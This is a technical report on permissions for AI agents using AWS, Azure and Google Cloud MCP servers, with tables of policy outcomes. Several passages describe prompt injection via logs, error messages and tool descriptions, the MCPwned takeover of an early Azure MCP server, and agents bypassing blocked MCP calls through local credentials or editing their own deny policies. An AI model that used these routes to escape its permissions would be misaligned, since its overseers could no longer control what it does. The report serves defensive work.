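In the second example, an agent may read files in Amazon S3 but not delete them. One statement allows listing a bucket (a container for files) and reading the files in it. Another denies deleting files or buckets if the request came through an AWS-managed MCP server. An administrator's agent therefore cannot delete either, even though the administrator can.

The first statement has no condition, so it lets people read the files too. It doesn't let them delete anything, so an engineer who needs to must get that permission from another policy.

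If this is the role's only policy, the agent can only read. If the role has broader permissions from elsewhere, the agent may still be able to destroy data, because the deny covers only two operations. It could overwrite a file, which destroys the contents if the bucket doesn't keep old versions. If the bucket does keep them, deleting an old version requires a different permission, which the example doesn't deny. The agent could also set a rule that makes S3 delete files after a certain number of days.

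Denying everything except approved operations is safer. IAM supports this with the element `NotAction`, which applies a statement to all actions except those it names. A company could deny agents everything except reading and listing, then exempt other operations as needed. New AWS operations would then be denied to agents by default.

### An example that locks people out

The third example concerns Amazon EKS (Elastic Kubernetes Service), which runs applications on clusters of machines. AWS has a separate managed MCP server for EKS. The example's stated aim is to allow EKS operations only through that server, not through the general AWS MCP Server.

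The policy allows all EKS operations if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equals `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`, and denies them if the key does not equal that name. AWS labelled the deny statement as covering operations "ViaOtherMCP", which suggests that it was meant to stop only other MCP servers.

However, a request that an engineer makes directly has no such key. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a condition that requires a key not to match is true when the key is absent. The deny therefore also applies to engineers who use the console or the command line, and to deployment scripts. No other policy can restore their access, because a deny overrides every allow. A team that copied the example might discover this only during an outage, when an engineer tries to repair a cluster by hand.

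Adding the boolean key to the deny statement repairs it:

```
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" },
  "StringNotEquals": { "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP": "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" }
}
```

IAM applies the statement only if both tests succeed. For a direct request the first one fails, whether the key is false or absent.

| Request to EKS | Value of `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` | AWS's deny | Repaired deny |
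|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, through the EKS server | `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Agent, through the AWS MCP Server | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | Applies | Applies |
| Engineer or script, directly | Absent | Applies | Does not apply |

The repaired policy no longer blocks engineers, but they still need another policy that allows them to use EKS. The allow statement lets an agent perform every EKS operation through the EKS server, including deleting a cluster.

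Using `StringNotEqualsIfExists` in the deny would not help either. IAM operators that end in `IfExists` make the condition true when the key is absent from the request, so the deny would still block the engineers.

### Where the marks stop

The keys show whether a request came through an AWS-managed MCP server, not whether a person or an agent made it. An agent may have other ways to make requests, so the keys don't guarantee the clear separation between people's and agents' permissions that AWS promises in its launch post.

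Coding agents can usually run commands on the engineer's laptop. If the AWS command-line tool is installed there, the agent can use it with the engineer's stored credentials, and the request reaches AWS without either key. Requests sent through self-run MCP servers, including one that AWS publishes for its own API, also lack both keys. This can happen without an attack. When a policy blocks a deletion through the MCP server, the model receives the refusal and may try the command line next.

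Browser sign-in helps with this because the OAuth client holds only a token for the MCP server. The proxy needs AWS credentials on the laptop, where the agent may be able to use them directly. If the laptop has no other AWS credentials, the agent has no easy way to make unmarked calls to AWS. But many engineers use the command-line tool themselves and would have to keep its credentials out of the agent's reach.

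The marks can also disappear after a permitted call. An agent might create a function in AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code in the cloud under an IAM role. If the function later deletes a file, the request comes from the function, not the MCP server. Companies can reduce this risk by denying agents `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to a service. Links from `get_presigned_url` may create a similar gap. Whoever uses one contacts S3 directly, so a policy that tests the MCP keys probably wouldn't match the download.

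Even on the marked route, an agent can do whatever its user's role allows. If that role is too broad, a prompt injection in a job's error message could lead the agent to use permissions that the engineer never needed for backups. An agent with permission to change IAM policies could also remove a deny from its own role. An SCP protects better against this because administrators of a member account cannot change it.

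The most reliable way to limit the agent is therefore to give it a separate role with only the permissions its work requires. This role restricts the agent on every route, provided the agent has no access to other credentials. AWS advises customers to start with restrictive policies and relax them as they learn what their agents need. The MCP keys then add a second barrier against operations that no agent should perform through the managed server, whatever its role.

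### Several accounts in one session

Companies often keep development, staging and production systems in separate AWS accounts, so that a mistake in one can't affect the others. AWS (2026) announced in June that an agent could work across several accounts in one session. For example, an engineer could ask the agent to compare a failed backup in staging with the same backup in production.

The feature relies on profiles, which are named sets of credentials on the engineer's machine. When the proxy starts, the engineer gives it a list of profiles the agent may use. The proxy adds an optional profile argument to the tools that need credentials. For each call, the model can specify a profile, and the proxy signs the request with that profile's credentials. If the model doesn't specify one, the proxy uses the first on the list. It rejects any profile not listed. The MCP server never receives the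 profile's name. The feature works only with signed requests, since an OAuth session is tied to a single role.

The proxy reliably uses the profile that the model chose, but the model can choose the wrong one, or leave the argument out and get the default. AWS's announcement therefore goes too far in claiming that, because each request specifies its profile, there is "no risk of commands reaching the wrong account." Text planted in a staging log could also cause the agent to change something in production, because one conversation now has credentials for both.

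AWS's profile guide is more careful. It suggests making a read-only profile the default and configuring the AI application to ask for approval before using a production profile. It also says the agent cannot discover or use profiles outside the list. This holds for calls through the proxy, but an agent that can run commands on the laptop may be able to read the other profiles from disk.

The proxy needs some care because it handles the credentials of every listed account. The instructions in AWS's launch post install a fixed version, whereas the example in the profile guide fetches the latest. With the second method, a malicious release could reach those credentials before anyone had examined it.

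### Private network endpoints

Banks and hospitals often require that traffic to their cloud accounts stay off the public internet. On AWS, they can use a VPC endpoint, which privately connects a customer's cloud network to an AWS service. In its March 2026 post, AWS promised such endpoints for its managed MCP servers "in the future". The endpoint would check whether the caller may use it, and the service behind it would then check the caller's IAM permissions as before.

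The AWS MCP Server does not appear to support private endpoints yet. As of 30 September 2026, AWS's list of changes to the server's documentation includes OAuth and the new Regions but not private endpoints. At least one other managed server does support them. AWS's *Configuring Interface VPC Endpoints for Amazon SageMaker Unified Studio MCP* explains how to set up a private connection to the MCP server for its data and machine learning platform.

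Until the AWS MCP Server offers the same, a company that forbids public endpoints has to do without it or make an exception. Companies that already restrict access by network should also test how their rules treat agents. Such rules often exempt requests that one AWS service forwards to another on a user's behalf. AWS describes the MCP server's requests as forwarded in this way, so the exemption may let in an agent that connected from outside the company's network.

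## Azure MCP Server: from one shared identity to each user's own

AWS runs its MCP server for the customer, but Azure MCP Server is an open-source program that customers install and run themselves. Whoever hosts it decides which identity it uses to call Azure. In its early remote form, the server used one identity for all callers and did not require them to sign in. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026), by Ariel Simon, describes how an attacker could take over such a server and, through it, possibly the company's whole Azure environment.

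### One identity for every caller

The early Azure MCP Server could run locally on an engineer's laptop or remotely for many clients. The remote server kept its own credentials for Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. When an engineer asked about failed backups, for example, the server signed in to Entra as itself and called Azure with its own permissions. Because all callers shared the server's identity, its requests to Azure didn't identify the user who had asked.

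The server didn't know who had asked either. Callers needed no token, only a network connection to the server.

A shared identity needs every permission that any of its users needs. Suppose a developer lists storage accounts, an on-call engineer restarts virtual machines and a database administrator deletes old databases. To serve all three, the server's identity needs permission to do all of these things, which lets the developer delete databases too. Token Security considers such an identity probably over-privileged for this reason.

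The shared identity's permissions also tend to grow. When a request fails for lack of permission, an administrator can fix it at once by giving the identity another role. Removing that role later might break someone's work, and by then nobody may remember who needed it. A company can limit this growth by running a separate server for each team, with an identity that has only the roles the team needs, but it then has more servers to maintain.

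### How a download option led to a takeover

Most of the server's tools performed one kind of operation, such as listing the keys in a vault. One much broader tool ran Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line program for managing Azure, on the server itself. AI models used it when no other tool suited a request. The server chose which program to run but let the caller supply all the arguments.

Simon first tried to make the tool start a different program. This didn't work, because the server passed all of the caller's input to Azure CLI as arguments. But Azure CLI can download files from cloud storage, and the caller could choose both the file and where the server saved it. Simon used this to overwrite a file that the operating system runs automatically. The new code then ran on the server, where it could read the server's Entra credentials.

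An attacker could call the server directly, without having to trick a model. Simon first asked a model to make the call, which was slow and unreliable, then sent the calls directly to the server, which worked consistently. Because direct calls bypass both the model and the AI application, training the model to refuse suspicious requests would not have stopped the attack, and neither would an approval prompt in the application.

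An attacker with the stolen credentials could call Azure directly and use all the identity's permissions, including those that no tool offered. If the identity had powerful roles in Entra, the attacker might gain control of the company's tenant, its directory of users and applications. The attacker would also have a foothold in the server's network and could tamper with the results sent to other users, for example by adding a prompt injection. Token Security demonstrated the takeover in its own test and reports no attacks on real companies.

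Token Security gives no CVE number for this flaw, which is easy to confuse with several similar ones. CVE-2026-26118 is a server-side request forgery flaw, which Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) places in versions before 2.0.0-beta.17. Another flaw affected a separate program called azure-cli-mcp. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32211* (2026) describes missing authentication in Azure MCP Server, which it rates 9.1 out of 10. That sounds closer to this flaw, but CIRCL's *CVE-2026-32211 (GCVE-0-2026-32211)* (2026) tags it as affecting only a hosted service, whereas Simon attacked the kind of server that customers run themselves.

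### What fixing one fault would have left

The takeover combined missing authentication, a shared identity and an unsafe tool. Fixing only one of them would have left serious risks:

| Single fix | What it would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Require callers to sign in | Use by people without an account | Any signed-in user could use the shared identity's permissions and take over the server through the unsafe tool |
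| Use each caller's own permissions | A reader borrowing an administrator's permissions through the tools | A user could still run code on the server and steal other users' tokens as they arrived |
| Remove the unsafe tool | This way of running code on the server | Anyone with network access could use the remaining tools with the shared identity's permissions |

The second fix in practice includes the first, because the server has to identify callers before it can use their permissions.

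Sign-in alone might not have prevented the harmful download, because a prompt injection could lead an employee's agent to make it using that employee's valid token. Removing the tool would have closed the quickest route to the credentials, but without sign-in, a stranger could still have managed the company's databases through the remaining tools.

### What Microsoft changed

Token Security says that after Simon's report, Microsoft removed the old remote transport and the tool that ran Azure CLI. A few weeks later, Microsoft released a version that had the newer Streamable HTTP transport, required sign-in and could act with each user's permissions.

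Sources differ on why Azure MCP Server dropped its old transport. A copy of the project's readme published by Archestra gives compatibility with current MCP clients as the reason to upgrade to version 0.4.0 or newer. *Analysis of Azure Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server for UK Government Adoption*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, attributes the change to security vulnerabilities. It also warns that Microsoft moved the project to a new code repository and archived the old one in September 2025. A company whose scripts still fetch the server from the old repository may be installing the vulnerable design.

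The current server still has tools related to the Azure CLI, but they find or write commands rather than run them. This protects a remote server, but on a laptop a coding agent may still run the suggested command in the terminal, as it can on AWS.

Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) describes the result of this redesign. Version 2.0, released in April 2026, has 276 tools for 57 Azure services. It also adds checks on the addresses that tools contact and protection against injected database queries.

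### Signing in on a laptop

By default, the server runs locally and uses a login that already exists on the engineer's machine. Glama's *Authentication and Security for Azure MCP Server*, a copy of an older Microsoft guide, gives the order in which the server looks for one:

1. credentials in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts
2. a login from Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool
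3. a login from Azure CLI
4. a login from Azure PowerShell, another command-line tool
5. a login from the Azure Developer CLI
6. a new login in a browser or account picker

The server uses the first credential that works, which may not be the one the engineer expects. If the environment variables contain a deployment script's credentials, the agent acts under the script's identity, even if the engineer is signed in to Azure CLI with their own account. Setting `AZURE_MCP_ONLY_USE_BROKER_CREDENTIAL` to `true` makes the server prompt the engineer to choose an account.

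As on AWS, the agent gets all the permissions of that login. Defra gives the example of a civil servant signed in as Owner of a production subscription (a container for resources that Azure bills together). An Owner has full control over the resources in the subscription, so the civil servant's agent does too, even if the question is only about storage costs. Microsoft intends the local server only for developers within the customer's organisation and warns against using it for external applications.

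### Hosting the server for a team

A company can instead run one remote server for many users. Microsoft's April announcement describes two ways for such a server to call Azure. The server can use a managed identity, which Azure assigns to a program so that the customer doesn't have to store a password or key, or on-behalf-of access, which keeps each user's own permissions.

With the managed identity option, users sign in, but the server still calls Azure with one shared identity. Microsoft's *Deploy a self-hosted remote Azure MCP Server* provides a template for this setup, which connects the server to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building agents. The Entra sign-in determines who can use the server, but everyone who gets in has the same permissions in Azure.

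Two names in the setup could mislead an administrator. The instructions include enabling a setting called "On-behalf-of login" on the connection to Copilot Studio. This setting appears to affect only how Copilot Studio signs in to the MCP server, because the server still uses the managed identity to access Azure. The connection also uses a scope called `Mcp.Tools.ReadWrite`, although the template gives the managed identity only the Reader role.

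The Reader role is a sensible default because it prevents the agent from changing or deleting resources. But the template grants the role for the whole subscription, so a contractor with access to one project could ask the agent about every project's storage accounts. Granting the role for only one resource group, a set of resources within the subscription, would reduce this risk.

A managed identity is still useful when there is no user whose permissions the server could use, such as when an agent checks for failed backups every night. It can also work for a team whose members all need the same limited access.

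### On-behalf-of access, step by step

Microsoft's engineers explain the exchange in Microsoft's *Building a Secure MCP Server with OAuth 2.1 and Azure AD* (2026). They built an MCP server for a customer that needed to look up user profiles in Microsoft Graph, the API for Entra and Microsoft 365 data. When the server calls Azure's management API, the steps are the same:

1. The client signs the user in with Entra and receives an access token for the MCP server.
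2. The server validates the token and its scopes.
3. The server sends the user's token to Entra, together with proof of its own identity and the name of the API it wants to call.
4. Entra checks that the server's application may call this API for users, then issues a second token. This token's audience is the API, and it still identifies the user.
5. The server calls the API with the second token, and Azure checks the user's permissions.

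The server never forwards the first token to Azure, so the exchange complies with MCP's ban on token passthrough. Microsoft's *On-behalf-of flows with MSAL.NET* describes the same pattern for web services in general.

In the third step, the server can prove its identity with a stored secret or, more safely, with a managed identity. An auditor therefore can't tell which design a server uses just by finding a managed identity. With on-behalf-of access, the managed identity needs no role in Azure because it only identifies the application to Entra. If it has a role such as Contributor, which allows changes and deletions, the auditor should find out why.

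The exchange took about 100 to 200 milliseconds in the engineers' project. Their server rejected any token with less than five minutes left, since it could expire during the exchange.

With an ordinary application, the user can approve access to a second API at login. Fox (2026), who describes a Python MCP server that calls Microsoft Graph, explains that this doesn't work when any MCP client may connect, because the server's developer can't make those clients request the extra permission. Instead, an administrator approves it in advance for all users. This approval doesn't give users any new permissions, but they no longer see a consent page for the second API, so the administrator should approve only what the tools need.

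Company sign-in rules can also interrupt the exchange. If Azure requires a second factor that the user hasn't yet provided, Entra can refuse to issue the second token. The server then has to tell the client to ask the user for that factor. A developer who makes the server fall back on a shared identity instead would lose the protection of running each request under the user's own identity.

On-behalf-of access also reduces what an intruder would gain by taking over the server, because no single identity there has everyone's permissions. The server's tools still have to be safe, since an intruder could collect the tokens of users who connect and exchange them as the server does. An administrator's token would be especially valuable.

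When requests run under each user's own identity, logs can also be used to identify the person behind a request. Microsoft (2026) says that with its separate MCP server for SQL databases, the database's audit log can record both the user and the application that acted for them.

### The same deletion under each design

Suppose two engineers each ask an assistant to delete the virtual machine `orders-test`. One has the Reader role, and the other is an administrator with the Contributor role. The NuGet download page for a recent version of the server, *Azure.Mcp 2.0.2*, lists deleting a virtual machine among the supported requests. In the early version, an agent could have used the Azure CLI tool for this.

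| Design | Reader asks | Administrator asks | Stranger on the network asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early remote server, shared identity with Contributor | Azure deletes the machine | Azure deletes the machine | Azure deletes the machine |
| Sign-in required, managed identity with Contributor | Azure deletes the machine | Azure deletes the machine | The server rejects the call |
| Sign-in required, managed identity with Reader | Azure refuses | Azure refuses | The server rejects the call |
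| On-behalf-of access | Azure refuses | Azure deletes the machine | The server rejects the call |

On-behalf-of access gives each engineer the result their own role allows. The only other setup that does this is a local server, provided it finds the right person's login.

When Azure refuses the reader's request, the server receives a 403 error. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts* lists a missing role, the wrong subscription and the wrong account among the causes. An administrator should check which cause applies before granting more permissions. If the request failed because the reader isn't allowed to delete machines, the refusal was correct.

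A deletion by the administrator's agent succeeds even if the agent was following an instruction in a log file. On-behalf-of access prevents the reader from using the administrator's permissions, but the administrator's own agent can still misuse them.

### Narrowing roles and tools

On Azure, an administrator limits an agent mainly through role assignments, each of which gives a principal a role over a subscription, a resource group or a single resource. Defra suggests custom roles for agents, such as one that allows restarting virtual machines but not deleting them. Such a role works best on a separate identity, because a broader role on the same identity would still allow deletion.

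Defra also recommends using Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management to grant powerful roles only for the duration of a task, which shortens the time in which an agent could do damage. But with on-behalf-of access, an administrator who activates such a role for their own work also makes it available to their agent.

The server has settings of its own that restrict its tools. Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?* gives these defaults:

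| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Off | When on, blocks all write operations |
| Namespace | All services | Limits the server to chosen services, such as storage |
| Tool | All tools | Limits the server to chosen tools |
| Mode | One tool per service | Determines how the server groups operations into tools |
| Disable user confirmation | Off | When on, lets tools return secrets without asking the user |

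With the read-only setting on, neither engineer could delete the virtual machine through the server. Both could still read anything their roles allow, including sensitive data.

In the default mode, as with AWS's `call_aws` tool, one lasting approval may cover both listing virtual machines and deleting them. Selecting individual tools switches the server to a mode where each operation is a separate tool, so approvals can be more precise. Exposing every tool in this mode can cause problems because the server has more than 200, and Visual Studio Code's Copilot accepts at most 128 per request. Selecting only a few tools avoids that limit and gives the agent fewer ways to make a mistake.

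The server asks for confirmation before it returns passwords, private keys and other secrets. Microsoft's examples of these prompts don't include deletions, so a company shouldn't rely on the prompts to prevent deletions. The NuGet readme also warns that agents may perform destructive actions and that some MCP clients may not support safeguards against them.

These settings are more reliable on a remote server, where an administrator controls them. On a laptop, an engineer can restart the server without them.

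### Giving the agent its own identity

So far, calls to Azure have used either the user's identity or the server's. Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities. Entra Diff's *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 Microsoft guide on using these identities with any MCP server that uses Entra for sign-in.

An agent that works for a signed-in user requests scopes such as `tool.read`, and its token shows that it is acting for that user. An agent that works without a signed-in user gets a token in its own name. An administrator can assign the agent an app role, such as `Tools.Execute.All`, and the MCP server checks the token for this role before running a tool. Neither agent needs a secret embedded in its code.

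If each agent has its own identity and the nightly backup checker starts behaving strangely, an administrator can withdraw its access without disabling a reporting agent that uses the same server. With a single shared key, the administrator would have to cut off both.

An app role controls which tools the agent can use on the MCP server but, unlike an Azure role, doesn't limit what the server can do in Azure. When an agent works without a user, the server has no user token to exchange, so it needs another identity, often a managed identity, to call Azure. If that identity can delete virtual machines, the server's check of the app role may be all that stops an agent with read-only access from deleting one.

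The guide warns developers not to write their own code for checking tokens, because a mistake could let unauthorised callers in, and recommends established libraries instead. Entra issues a token only if the server address in the client's request exactly matches the one the administrator registered, so an extra slash causes an error. A company that uses several addresses for the same server has to register each of them.

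### Is the server ready for government use?

Defra's undated assessment considers the server suitable for innovation labs, test environments and non-critical development. It rules out use in critical national infrastructure, and in production systems that handle OFFICIAL information unless extensive extra controls are added. OFFICIAL is the lowest of the British government's three classifications and covers most government work. Another part of the assessment is less strict and accepts OFFICIAL workloads if the department uses private networks and data centres in the United Kingdom. The assessment excludes SECRET and TOP SECRET systems.

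One of Defra's main objections was that the server was still a public preview, with no guarantee of uptime or support. Microsoft has since partly addressed this with the first stable version, 1.0, announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and version 2.0, which followed in April 2026. But the readme for version 2.0.2 still labels remote hosting a preview, even though Microsoft presented it as the main new feature of 2.0. A department that wants to host the server for many users should ask Microsoft which support terms apply.

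The other conditions remain largely up to the department:

| Defra's condition | Position in later versions |
|---|---|
| Use a managed identity for a shared server | Still possible, with on-behalf-of access as an alternative |
| Enable only the tools that each role needs | Settings exist, but the server offers every tool and allows changes by default |
| Require a person to approve tool calls | The server asks before returning secrets; approval of other calls depends on the AI application |
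| Log every call centrally, with the user and the arguments | Microsoft's template adds a monitoring service, but the department has to check what it records |
| Keep the server off the public internet for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE information | The department has to set up the private network |
| Control the usage data that goes to Microsoft | Collection is on by default, but the department can turn it off |

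The condition on private networks may be hard to meet with Microsoft's Copilot Studio template, because Copilot Studio runs in Microsoft's cloud and has to reach the server at a web address. The department would need a private connection between Copilot Studio and the server.

Defra recommends a managed identity because it separates the server's permissions from those of any individual, which limits the damage if someone steals a user's account. This works if the server has fewer permissions than its users. Someone who steals an Owner's account could only read resources through a server with the Reader role, although they might still use the account elsewhere. But if the server has the Contributor role, someone who steals a Reader's account could use the server to delete resources.

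The recommendation also makes Defra's logging condition harder to meet. With a managed identity, Azure records only the server as the caller, so the department has to match Azure's logs with the server's own to find the person responsible. On-behalf-of requests carry the user's identity to Azure. On-behalf-of access is therefore usually the better choice now for tools that can change or delete resources, while a managed identity with the Reader role suits a server that only reads data.

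## Google Cloud's MCP servers: permission to call tools and screening of content

Google runs its MCP servers itself, as AWS does, but it offers a separate server for each service. An analyst's assistant connects to one server for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and to another for files in Cloud Storage. In *50+ fully managed MCP servers now available for Google Cloud services*, Nagarajan and Gong report more than 50 servers in spring 2026, some still in preview. They cover virtual machines, databases and logs, as well as Gmail and Google Maps.

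Separate servers make it easier to write precise rules. BigQuery's server has eight tools, most with one narrow purpose, so administrators can allow some and block others. AWS's server instead covers thousands of operations with a few broad tools.

### On by default since March 2026

During the preview, which began in December 2025, customers had to turn on each MCP server separately. Since 17 March 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026), enabling a service in a project (Google's basic container for resources) also makes that service's MCP server available. New projects have BigQuery enabled from the start, so the BigQuery MCP server is available in them without anyone at the company choosing to turn it on.

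On the same day, Google withdrew an older organisation-wide policy setting for restricting MCP servers. Companies that had used it to block MCP had one month's notice to write an IAM deny policy instead. If they missed the notice, their block stopped working just as Google began turning the servers on.

Google Cloud's *Manage MCP servers* explains that anyone can retrieve the lists of tools, prompts and resources without signing in. Calling a Google Cloud tool requires permission, however, so an available server doesn't by itself give anyone access to the company's data.

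### Two permissions for every call

Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* describes two checks on each call. The call fails unless the principal has both `mcp.tools.call`, which permits the use of MCP tools in the project, and whatever permission the underlying resource requires. To read the description of a BigQuery dataset, for example, an agent also needs `bigquery.datasets.get`.

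Google's extra permission for calling MCP tools lets an administrator decide who may connect an agent at all, without changing what those people can do in the console. The MCP Tool User role grants this permission, but other predefined roles may include it too, so an auditor should search for the permission itself, not just that role. AWS dropped a similar permission in early 2026.

Unless the administrator adds a condition, MCP Tool User covers all the Google Cloud MCP servers in the project. A condition can limit it to certain services, and since July 2026 to certain tools. There are two exceptions:

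- **Google servers outside Google Cloud.** IAM cannot control them, and they don't require the MCP Tool User role. Google Maps, for example, accepts an API key, so the company has to restrict the key instead.
- **The Resource Manager server.** This service organises a company's projects and folders. Conditions that test the MCP service or tool don't work on its server, so the agent's permissions on the projects and folders have to limit it.

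### Whose identity the agent uses

As on AWS, an agent can sign in as the person using it, which gives it all of that person's permissions. For production systems, Google Cloud recommends a separate identity with only the permissions the agent needs. This can be a service account, which an administrator attaches to the cloud machine where the agent runs. An agent hosted elsewhere can use workload identity federation to sign in with an identity from another provider, so the company doesn't have to store a Google key where the agent runs.

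Google also offers Agent Identity, which gives each agent its own identity. By default, multiple programs cannot share this identity, although they can share a service account. Other principals cannot impersonate it, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. Google ties the agent's access tokens to a cryptographic certificate, so someone who steals only a token cannot use it. The certificate does not protect against prompt injection.

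Google's servers support neither Dynamic Client Registration nor Client ID Metadata Documents, although the July 2026 specification recommends the latter. For browser sign-in, the customer must register each AI application in Google Cloud and copy the resulting client ID and secret into it. This takes more work than using AWS's list of approved agents, but it lets the customer choose its own applications. A deny policy can then block every client ID except the approved one. But the ID is weak proof of which program is calling, because another program could use a copied ID and secret.

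A token's scopes can't always restrict an agent to read-only access. The server for Cloud Run, which hosts applications, accepts a read-only scope, but Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server* lists only one scope, which allows both viewing and managing data. An analyst who wants an agent that can only read BigQuery therefore has to rely on IAM. The token's lifetime also limits access. A token that the analyst creates on the command line and pastes into the application's settings expires after an hour by default, or after up to 12 hours on request.

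### Rules that separate reading from writing

A Google deny policy can test four facts about a tool call: the service, the tool's name, the client ID and whether the tool only reads data. Google's example for blocking tools that write uses this condition:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

IAM uses the first `false` as the default value if a tool has no read-only label, so the policy blocks unlabelled tools as well as those Google has marked as able to write. The example applies to all users, but an administrator can name particular agents instead.

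These tests work only with `mcp.tools.call`. On AWS, a policy can deny file deletion whenever the request comes through a managed MCP server. Google has no equivalent because MCP attributes cannot be combined with the permission to delete, so an administrator can block a tool but not a single operation within it.

This matters most for the Google Cloud CLI server, which runs commands from Google's command-line tools. One of its tools, `run_gcloud_command`, can list virtual machines or delete them. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* warns that the tool "is NOT restricted to read-only commands." A policy against write tools should block it entirely, including harmless commands such as listing virtual machines. If the company allows the tool, only the agent's other permissions determine which commands succeed.

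Allow policies can check the service and the tool's name, but not the read-only label. Listing permitted tools by name also guards against tools that a trusted server adds later, a risk described in Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*. A deny policy on write tools would block a new tool that deletes data but not one that reads it. If an allow policy lists permitted tools by name, the agent can't use either new tool until an administrator adds it to the list, provided no other policy grants the agent broader access.

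### An analyst's agent that may query but not change data

Suppose a company wants an analyst's agent to answer questions about its orders without being able to alter them. The administrator gives the agent its own service account and sets up these rules:

- The agent has the MCP Tool User role, with a condition that limits it to the BigQuery server.
- It may run queries in the project and read the orders dataset. It has no permission to change data.
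- A deny policy stops it from calling tools that can write.

The BigQuery server has two tools for running queries. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, `execute_sql_readonly` accepts only SELECT statements, which read data. `execute_sql` accepts any statement, including one that deletes a table.

| What the agent tries | Result | Rule that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders with `execute_sql_readonly` | Succeeds | The agent has every permission it needs |
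| Change an order with `execute_sql_readonly` | Fails | The tool accepts only SELECT statements |
| Change an order with `execute_sql` | Fails | The deny policy blocks write tools |
| Read orders with `execute_sql` | Fails | The deny policy tests the tool, not the query |
| Read the payroll dataset with `execute_sql_readonly` | Fails | The agent has no permission to read that dataset |
| Delete the orders table through the Google Cloud CLI server | Fails | The MCP Tool User role covers only the BigQuery server |
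| Delete the orders table by calling BigQuery's API directly | Fails | The agent has no permission to change data |

In several of these cases, a second rule would also have stopped the agent. But the rules on MCP tools don't apply to the direct API call, because it doesn't go through an MCP server. If the agent made the call using the account of an analyst who may edit orders, the deletion would succeed. As on AWS and Azure, a coding agent that can run commands on a laptop might try a direct call after the MCP server refuses a request.

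The administrator also has to decide where to attach the deny policy, because a tool call made through one project can reach resources in another. BigQuery lets a query in one project read tables in another. For the Google Cloud CLI server, Google Cloud says the project named in the tool call is unrelated to the project named in the command, so an agent could call the tool through a test project and run a command against production. A deny policy attached only to the production project probably wouldn't stop that call. Attaching it to the whole organisation, or to a folder that contains both projects, is safer.

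It is also not entirely clear which BigQuery tools the policy blocks. Google's guide describes `execute_sql` as the only tool that isn't read-only, but the reference also lists `cancel_job`, which stops a running query. The administrator should test whether the deny policy covers `cancel_job`.

An agent with read-only access could still pass customers' addresses to an email tool. Each query returns at most 3,000 rows, but the server sets no limit of its own on the number of calls, so the agent could retrieve a large table over many calls.

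### How Model Armor screens a call

IAM checks who is calling which tool, but it doesn't look for planted instructions in the data that comes back. Google offers a separate filter, Model Armor, that examines text on its way to and from AI models. It is optional for MCP, and Google Cloud describes how it works with Google's servers:

1. An administrator enables Model Armor and creates a floor setting, which is the minimum set of filters for a project. The setting has to include Google's MCP servers and tell Model Armor to block matches.
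2. When an agent calls a tool, Model Armor checks the request, including its arguments.
3. If nothing matches a filter, the server runs the tool.
4. Model Armor checks the result before it reaches the agent. If the tool failed, it checks the error message, where an attacker could also have planted instructions.
5. If Model Armor finds a match in the request or the result, it blocks the call. The agent receives an error or an empty response. With logging on, Model Armor also records the kind of threat it found.

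An attacker might put an instruction in an order's comment field, telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The analyst's query is harmless, so it passes the first check. Model Armor may catch the instruction when it screens the result, which contains the comment.

If the refusal reaches the agent as an empty response, the agent may tell the analyst that there were no orders that day. Blocking the result also would not undo any change the tool had already made to data.

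Google's sample configuration turns on a filter for malicious links and one for dangerous content, but contains no setting for the prompt injection filter. Administrators who copy the command and expect protection against planted instructions need to check that this filter is on.

Administrators can also set the confidence level at which Model Armor acts. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that a lower threshold detects more but may cause more false alarms. The same floor setting applies to other Google AI services in the project, so changing it to stop false alarms on MCP calls can also affect those services.

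Screening can itself expose data, because Model Armor records the entire text of requests and results when logging is on. If the analyst's agent looks up customers' addresses, the addresses end up in a log that other staff may be able to read. Model Armor is also available only in certain regions, and some calls may leave the region where the company has to keep its data.

### What passes unscreened

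Model Armor lets these messages through without checking them:

- lists of tools, including the tools' descriptions
- resources, which are files and other data that a server offers for the model to read
- notifications from the server
- protocol errors, such as a reply to a malformed request
- what Google calls "Streamable HTTP/SSE for MCP", which probably means streamed messages, since Google's servers use Streamable HTTP for ordinary calls too

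It also doesn't check calls to Google MCP servers that are missing from its list of supported products.

Model Armor therefore can't catch an instruction hidden in a tool description, because the description arrives with the unscreened list of tools. The danger is small for Google's own servers, since Google writes their descriptions. Other companies' servers connected to the same agent pose a greater risk, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the floor setting for Google's MCP servers doesn't cover them.

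Suppose the analyst adds a charting tool from an unknown developer. The tool's description contains an instruction to fetch all customer records before drawing any chart. The model then sends BigQuery an ordinary SELECT query. Model Armor checks the query but is unlikely to block it, because nothing in it looks malicious. The agent's IAM permissions are a better defence, since they determine whether the agent can read the customer records.

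The gap for resources is more serious on Google's own servers. Nagarajan and Gong write that Google has added support for resources to these servers. A resource can contain text from outside the company, just as a query result can, but Model Armor checks only the query result. Before relying on Model Armor, a company should find out which of its agents read resources.

### How well the filter detects attacks

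Published tests of Model Armor give very different results, and none of them used MCP calls. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, tested several filters on chat prompts, about a third of them malicious. The filters from AWS, Microsoft and Google all scored above 80% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. In a second test, which used an automated attack tool, each of the three blocked 95% to 97% of the attack prompts. Higher sensitivity settings caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

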